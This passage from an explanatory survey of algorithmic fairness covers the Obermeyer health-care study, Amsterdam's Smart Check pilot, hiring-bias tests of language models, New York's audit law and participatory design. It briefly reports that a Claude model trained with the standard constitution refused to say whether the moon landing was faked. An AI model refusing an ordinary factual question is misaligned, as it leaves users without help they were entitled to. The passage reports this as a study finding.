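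The third founding study found bias in an algorithm that looked fair by its own measure. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra attention to people with complex needs. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

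The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the team and the developer had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

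This algorithm would have passed a calibration test against cost. Every definition above either uses the outcome Y or leaves outcomes out, so researchers cannot use any of them to check whether Y records the right thing. The problem was fairly easy to fix in this case because the hospital already had records of how ill people were. The same fix is not available in Broward County, which has no record of who committed crimes without being caught.

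### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

By 2019, a city that wanted to use a risk score could learn from all of this. Amsterdam had particular reason to be careful because a Dutch government algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents, most of them from migrant families. That year the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications worth investigating. An investigation is unpleasant even for applicants who have done nothing wrong, since investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people at home.

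The city took extensive precautions. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning officials could inspect, and consulted Deloitte, academics and its own data protection officer. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates advised the city to stop.

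The training data were less reassuring. They consisted of about 3,400 previously investigated applications, more than half of which investigators had found worth pursuing, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. If caseworkers had been harder on some groups, the model could learn to do the same.

Officials then had to choose a definition of fairness. Figures for the model's first version, published with Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much this choice mattered.

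| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of harmless applicants flagged (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that every group should bear an equal share of the burden of wrongful investigations.

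By this standard the first model failed. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The data scientists responded by *reweighting* the training data. Among past applicants with real problems, they gave non-Western cases less weight and Western cases more. Among those without problems, they did the reverse. The gap nearly disappeared, but the two groups then differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. A gap between parents and other applicants, which nobody had been trying to correct, also grew. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still improve on several of them together.

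In mid-2023 the city ran about 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations came from a threshold set too low, which would have been easy to fix, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. With so few applications, some of the reversal could be due to chance.

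In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the people involved disagree about what went wrong. The project's manager wanted another year to refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought that using such a model on real people was a bad idea that no amount of testing could fix. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to human caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals by the city's own measurements.

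Berkers points out something the usual account misses, which is that the city knew about its caseworkers' bias only because it had measured them for comparison with the machine. The same measurements gave the city a reason to stop the pilot after a few months, whereas other agencies had let much worse systems run for years without checking. Smart Check is one discouraging case for whether careful people can build a fair fraud detector, but a fairly encouraging one for whether fairness measurements can catch a bad system early.

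### Testing language models for bias

A recruiter can now paste a CV into a language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. Nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have been good at the job, so researchers lack the outcome Y they need to calculate error rates. They instead borrow a method from labour economics, the *correspondence experiment*, in which employers receive applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a race or gender. In one American experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

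Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an experiment on fourteen language models. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked every model to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It preferred the white-sounding name in 953 of these and the Black-sounding name in 443, a net advantage of 2.12 percentage points for white candidates, which is almost the same as the human figure.

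Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' post-training first overcorrected the prejudice in the training text and then settled closer to neutral. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the study from 2023, so their comparison relies on a single early model.

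Five months later, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men. The team made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models then estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

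The two results are compatible, because a model might well put more women through to interview and then suggest paying them less. Gao and colleagues changed little besides the name and asked for a yes or no. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and adjectives, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a smaller test with the same adjectives in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it made up between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

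The setting of a test can affect measured bias as much as the question asked. In a 2025 study that Keita and colleagues cite, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the job and the company. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, several times larger than any racial gap Gao and colleagues found with their bare prompt. A company will therefore learn little about bias in its own screening tool from published averages and will have to test the tool with its own prompts. This has some legal urgency, since in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

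### Why open-ended text is harder

Hiring tests work because the researcher makes the model give a number or a yes-or-no answer. Most chatbot requests have no such answer. To calculate a false positive rate, researchers need decisions that are either right or wrong, a record of which they were, and the group each affected person belongs to. A user who asks for advice about a quarrel with a landlord gets several paragraphs that may be good in some respects and poor in others. There is no agreed correct reply to compare them with, the user may never have mentioned race or gender, and the same question may get a different reply tomorrow. The reply may also harm people outside the conversation, as when a story makes every nurse a woman.

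Open-ended text has no right or wrong answers, so researchers measure something narrower. Some ask multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, which can be marked right or wrong but are far from ordinary use. One study that Keita and colleagues review found almost no bias in benchmark answers and the most bias when models gave advice on salary negotiation. Other researchers swap a name in the prompt and compare the two texts. Keita and colleagues did this with models' written assessments of CVs, using dictionaries of words that psychologists associate with warmth and with agency (roughly, assertiveness and competence). Assessments of women contained more warmth words and fewer agency words. The difference shrank sharply when the team removed the adjectives they had put into the CVs, which showed that much of it came from the models repeating those adjectives.

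Even a real difference in wording is hard to judge. "Warm" may help an applicant for a nursing job and hurt an applicant for a management one, and counting words does not capture that. Different responses also don't necessarily mean unequal treatment. If a user says she is a Muslim woman and asks for dating advice, the reply a secular man would get might serve her worse than a different one.

### Does the mathematics leave out too much?

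The best-known criticism of this approach came from within the field. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, and that calling software fair is a category mistake. Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its context, but according to the paper, fairness depends mostly on that context.

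They describe five "traps" that follow from this habit. In the *framing trap*, researchers leave out part of the system that decides the outcome. A risk score may come with a guarantee of equal error rates, but a judge decides whether to release or detain the defendant. If judges follow the score only sometimes, or more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee no longer applies to the actual decisions. In the *portability trap*, researchers carry a tool or definition from one setting to another, such as from hiring to bail, as though the difference didn't matter.

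The *formalism trap* is the mistake of assuming that an equation can capture the full meaning of fairness. Under the law, fairness depends on reasons and procedure as well as results. An employer may dismiss a worker for being late but not for being Black, although the outcome is the same. American regulators have a rule of thumb that a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's is suspicious, but this is only the start of a legal argument. The employer can show that its selection test was necessary, and the worker can show that a less harmful one existed. Mathematics also cannot determine which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to use. Selbst and colleagues suggest that a court should perhaps worry most about false positives, which keep people in jail, and an employer about false negatives, which end an applicant's chances. They want people to be able to dispute such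 judgements, since reasonable people could disagree with either one.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises the remaining two traps. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. The *solutionism trap* is forgetting that the best answer may involve no technology.

Some of the replies accept most of this and still defend measurement. *Fair by design* (2024) points out that both simple and sophisticated ideas of fairness can be expressed mathematically, so that engineers can act on them. It also warns that the measures are easy to game, since anyone can meet a demographic parity target on paper by selecting a few more people from the right group. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Mateusz Dolata and colleagues agree that people and technology produce unfairness together, but argue that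 a formal measure can be adequate, depending on the state of the system around it. Selbst and colleagues themselves call most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms. Chouldechova had already written in 2017 that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green accepts the proofs but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from them. An analyst who considers only a single decision, such as whether to detain a defendant, faces a hard choice between calibration and equal error rates and can at best balance the two. Green wants reformers to look instead at why the groups' base rates differ and why a high score should lead to punishment. In the worked example above, the gap in false positive rates would do much less damage if a flag led to an offer of help. This is persuasive advice for a legislature,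 but it is less useful to an official who has to decide this month whether to switch a model on and can change neither the base rates nor the penalty.

The harshest critics would want that official to refuse. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that scholars in the humanities want engineers to ask whether some systems should exist, because no classification can capture the lives of the people it sorts. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, calls it a difficult question whether governments should give up on fraud-detection algorithms, though she suspects it might be better to prevent the fraud. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model would do less harm when it was wrong, but it could still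 overlook migrants more often than other people, and the city would need to measure the same error rates to find out.

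## How do audits and disclosure hold developers to account?

Amsterdam's fairness measurements had an effect because an official had the power to stop the pilot and did so. Most figures about AI systems never reach anyone in that position. Accountability requires someone to explain a particular thing to someone else, who judges it by a standard and can impose a consequence if it falls short. A company that publishes its product's error rates has explained something, but it isn't accountable if nobody can judge the figures or act on them.

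### Audits inside the company

A company can audit an AI system before releasing it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit for this purpose and illustrates it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when customers smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. The auditors judge the systems against principles the consultancy has adopted, such as privacy and non-discrimination.

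In the *scoping* stage, the auditors read the product plan and hardly examine the software. Independent experts and members of marginalised groups help them write an ethical review of whom the system will affect and how. The auditors also write an assessment of its wider social impact. At this point, the worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer, but a mistake by the abuse tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

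In the next stage, *mapping*, the auditors record who built which part and interview them, because individually sensible decisions can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique common in aerospace, in which engineers list the foreseeable ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. The photo booth now looks less harmless, because it may not work for autistic people or for people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual.

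During *artifact collection*, the auditors gather the project's documents against a checklist. If any are missing, the auditors can write them or make the engineers do so. Two of these documents have become standard in the field. A *model card* describes how developers built a trained model, what they assumed, what the model is for, which data they tested it on, and how well it works for different groups of people. A *datasheet* records how someone collected a dataset, whether the data concern people, whether anyone reviewed the ethics, and which uses are suitable. In the photo booth example, the model card includes a warning that someone might misuse the detector by treating a smile as a sign of happiness. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training pictures belong to people aged 45 or younger.

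In the *testing* stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious failures on their list. They might test the abuse tool on invented families, varying details that correlate with race or income, to see whether it has learned to treat poverty as a sign of abuse. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

Finally, in *reflection*, they compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth's makers might retrain the detector on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on. The consultancy might delay or cancel the abuse tool. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

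The procedure makes engineers explain a great deal, but only to colleagues, and managers decide what happens afterwards. Raji and colleagues don't say how unequal error rates must be before a product fails the audit, though they point out that safety engineers usually set such a limit. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and could end up managing its reputation. Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote the paper. Their departures from Google had nothing to do with an audit, but an internal auditor at the company would almost certainly have seen them as a warning.

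Publishing a model card or datasheet lets more people see what a developer reports about a model or dataset, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing it. The developer still chooses what to report, and a reader who suspects that a figure is wrong usually has no way to check it. The documents are probably most useful as source material for an outside audit.

### Outside auditors and the companies they name

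Outside auditors don't depend on the developer for their salaries, but they usually see much less than internal auditors do. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis products by sending them photographs, as any customer could. An auditor working this way can show that error rates differ but often cannot show why, because companies treat training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. An auditor who uses a product in ways the company hasn't approved may also breach its terms of service and, in the United States, a federal anti-hacking law.

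Obermeyer's team could trace the bias in the health-care algorithm to its use of cost because they had patients' medical records as well as the algorithm's scores. Even with such access, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, an auditor has to decide what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, and whether to examine the software alone or the whole decision it feeds into.

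*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides the best evidence that an audit without inside access can change products. It examines what companies did after *Gender Shades*. Before publicly naming the companies in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, in which researchers privately warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. They sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 with the company names removed, and made the names public the following February. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same photographs and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered.

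| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their overall error rates also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement in fairness had not reduced overall accuracy.

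Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The comparison shows only that in 2018 they performed about as badly as the named companies had a year earlier. It is also impossible to separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of simply learning about the fault. The original paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection of photographs, so the named companies may have tuned their products to this kind of test. IBM's own version of the test counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. It gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured.

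The improvement was also limited to a narrow task. In 2019 the American government's standards institute tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM tried to fix the bias by building a more varied collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the people in them had never agreed to that use.

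Three large companies changed their products within months because of a study that none of them had commissioned. The study was aimed at the public and put pressure on the companies through bad publicity, which works best on well-known firms that compete with one another. Bad publicity is much less of a threat to an employer that rents an obscure program to sort CVs.

### New York City makes audits compulsory

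In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. An independent auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

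The auditor's main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool puts forward 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, the threshold in American regulators' 80% rule of thumb. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. A technical critique, *Local Law 144* (2023), argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

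A more basic problem is that few audits can be found. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, has done an audit and kept it private, or is breaking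 the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation called "null compliance".

The definition had once been broader. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, blames industry lobbying for narrowing it until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the paper's authors had submitted comments on the rules through civil society organisations, so they were not neutral, but the low count of published audits fits their account. Employers also had a financial reason to read the definition narrowly, because publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who might sue. *Null Compliance* calculates the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more.

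The law doesn't make an employer stop using a tool that gets a bad result. Its drafters expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid biased employers and software makers to compete to be fairer. But avoiding an employer is hard for people who need a job, and the law doesn't require the employer to offer them a human alternative, though another law might.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so that others can check the results.

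In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This result is less favorable than that of the earlier compliance study, where 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit reports ratios for many groups, so it can include one low ratio among many high ones.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, often because applicants don't have to give it. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation, which can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and there are 50 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would drop to 0.6. Under extreme assumptions like these,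 Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share was 28%. The lower figure seems more realistic, but it is still high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8.

Some audits contain no information about bias. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" if there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Other audits used pooled data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Some employers later posted a new audit at the same web address, which erased the old one.

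The city caught little of this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Three quarters of the state's test calls to the city's information line never reached the department responsible for the law. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 had already published an audit, so the city's review left out employers that had not published one.

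Sources disagree about whether the city could have investigated violations without first receiving a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, conducts these audits for employers, report the Comptroller's view that the law allows such investigations but the department rarely makes them. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up ways of finding violations nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the 17 potential problems. The accepted changes should make complaints easier to file, but they won't help applicants who don't know that a tool was involved.

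### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act avoids one weakness of the New York law by placing duties on the companies that develop AI systems as well as on those that use them. Its "high-risk" category includes software that screens job applicants and systems that assess people for credit or public benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and report serious incidents to the authorities. For most high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance, much as in an internal audit, but they must meet a legal standard and can face heavy fines if they don't.

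None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already fall under European safety rules, 2 August 2028.

Several American states rely more on liability than on published audits. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that an employer can break anti-discrimination law through an automated system. They also make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a case. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Colorado has had rules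 against algorithmic bias in insurance since late 2023, and *Auditing Work* notes that they don't require an independent audit. The state also passed a much broader law in 2024, but legislators voted the next year to delay it.

Under this approach an employer faces a court and possible damages, which are more serious consequences than in New York. But someone has to suspect discrimination and be able to afford a case. An advantage is that lawsuits can also target software vendors, as the case against Workday shows.

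### When an audit makes a bad system look good

Critics of auditing worry about "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a doubtful product look respectable. In one example from New York, an audit based entirely on test data rated results on a scale of green, yellow and red, and every result was green. In another, a vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't say how many applicants were in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

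The criticism is sound, but it doesn't show that the city would be better off without the law. Researchers could expose the random scores and the missing applicants only because the law required employers to publish something. A poor audit does most harm when readers take it as proof that nothing is wrong, and employers and vendors have good reason to encourage that reading.

The usual proposals for improving audits are protected access, auditor independence and incident reporting. The auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. A legal right to the data, along with protection from lawsuits for researchers who test a system in good faith, would let auditors look for causes as well as symptoms. People who want outside checks on AI companies' safety claims need much the same access and protection. These measures would not have fixed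 New York's main problem, though, because an auditor can't examine a tool that an employer doesn't admit to using.

Auditor independence is hard to secure. New York's Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer's success, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Finance and environmental regulation have professional standards for auditors and a body that can deal with malpractice. In New York, by contrast, the people doing the audits could not agree on who counted as a legitimate auditor.

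Incident reporting starts from the harm instead of the system. It resembles the monitoring of medical devices, whose makers keep watching for problems after a product goes on sale. It suits obvious accidents like the Tempe crash, but it suits discrimination in hiring much less well. A rejected applicant sees an ordinary rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them, so regular measurement would still be necessary.

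Lawmakers could also set a minimum impact ratio and ban tools that fall below it. This would add a penalty for low ratios, which Local Law 144 lacks, but it would also give employers a stronger motive to pick the data or the version of a model that produces a passing figure. A minimum is therefore much more useful if auditors are independent and can see everything. Gerchick and colleagues propose a less demanding change, with employers filing every audit with the enforcement agency and the agency keeping a permanent public collection. New York could also make employers declare every automated screening tool they use, including any they consider exempt. That would probably do more than a better formula, because the city could then take action against employers that use a tool without declaring it.

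## What changes when affected people help to design AI?

Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could advise the city to stop building Smart Check, but the city was free to ignore the advice. The Scandinavian trade unions that helped to start participatory design wanted their members to have more than an advisory role. In *News from Nowhere*, Stewart-Halevy traces the practice to four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories where, from 1970, computer scientists and off-duty workers studied how automation was affecting people's jobs. According to *Designing Democracy*, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, one of the pioneers, worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union in the early 1970s as he became more interested in the social consequences of computers.

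The best-known project, UTOPIA, began in 1981. Sjögren and Sundblad recall in *Co-operative Design* that the Nordic graphic workers' unions started it themselves. The unions wanted computer tools for newspaper production that would use their members' skills. Workers and researchers tried out ideas on mock-ups, including one of a printer, so that people who had never programmed could criticise a design before anyone built it.

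The Scandinavian researchers wanted to change who made decisions, which consultation doesn't do because the employer still decides after hearing from staff. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes their "collective resource" approach, which taught workers about new technology so that their unions could bargain over it. A union can refuse a deal, which is much harder for one worker in a focus group. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same period to make better products faster and at lower cost. The office workers they brought in might get a better program, but they gained no power over their jobs.

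### A scale of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, described citizen participation as a ladder, with empty rituals at the bottom and citizen control at the top. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapts this ladder and several other traditions into four levels of participation in AI projects. The scale below adds a lower level, for people who are only informed, and puts veto power at the top.

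| Level | What participants can do |
|---|---|
| Informed | Learn about a system that other people design |
| Consulted | Give opinions, which the designers may ignore |
| Included | Discuss options that the designers have set |
| Collaborating | Help to create the options |
| Owning | Run the process, decide the outcome and veto a system |

The level of participation in a project can differ from one decision to another. The graphic workers' unions owned UTOPIA as a research project, since they started it and helped set its aims, but they still had to bargain with newspaper managers over what to install. The American office workers and Amsterdam's council were consulted.

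### WeBuildAI

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers who carry surplus food from shops to charities. Someone must choose a charity for each donation before the food spoils. The nearest one saves the driver time, but one further away may serve poorer people. These decisions come up too often for the people affected to make each one together, so Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's staff design an algorithm to make them.

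Each participant saw two possible recipients for a donation, described by such things as travel time, local poverty and how recently each had received food, and picked one. They repeated this for many pairs. A program then estimated how much each factor mattered to that person. In simplified form, the resulting model gives every recipient a score:

score = (w₁ × travel time) + (w₂ × poverty rate) + (w₃ × weeks since last donation) + …

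The program adjusts the weights (the w's) until the recipients the person chose mostly score higher than the ones they rejected. Someone who keeps choosing poor but distant recipients ends up with a large positive weight on poverty and only a small negative one on travel time. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and then decide whether that rule or the learned model represented them better.

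When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The rankings are combined using the Borda count, a voting method that gives each recipient points based on its place in every ranking. Suppose five models rank three recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three models rank a pantry first, a shelter second and a school third. The other two rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. The shelter wins with seven points, against six for the pantry and two for the school. Most of the models ranked the pantry first, but none ranked the shelter last. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and they gave the most weight to the service's staff.

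The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. *WeBuildAI* also reports a fairer process and a fairer distribution of food, and the work exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff made decisions. People's confidence in a model they have just helped to build is weak evidence that it is accurate. The improved distribution is better evidence, though it comes from running the algorithm on past donation records. On the scale, the participants were collaborating, since they shaped the rule itself. They didn't own the project, because the researchers had chosen the method and a dispatcher would still make the final choice from the algorithm's recommendations.

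### Collective Constitutional AI

Unlike a food charity, a chatbot's developer can't name most of the groups its algorithm affects. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles, the *constitution*. A model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the answer that better fits one of the principles. Training then makes the model more likely to answer in that way. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

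The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the survey company didn't track race. Participants used a website called Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant.

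To choose among these, the team used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement then got a score for *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, so if 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree, it is 0.76. If only half of the second group agrees, the score falls to 0.475, even though a clear majority of all participants still supports the statement. The cut-off was about 0.72. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded the rest as training instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

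About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and access for disabled people, and described good behaviour more often than bad. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
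| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use a rating system like the one for chess players. The standard model's 22-point lead on harmlessness means that raters preferred it in about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether models fill gaps in the information with stereotypes, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

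In another test, the public model's opinions were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans at every political position, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. That seems consistent with what participants asked for, since people can want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their politics.

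The results are encouraging, but they come from a single pair of models. The study didn't directly test whether either model followed its principles. A later paper on designing constitutions, *C3AI* (2025), notes that this question was still open.

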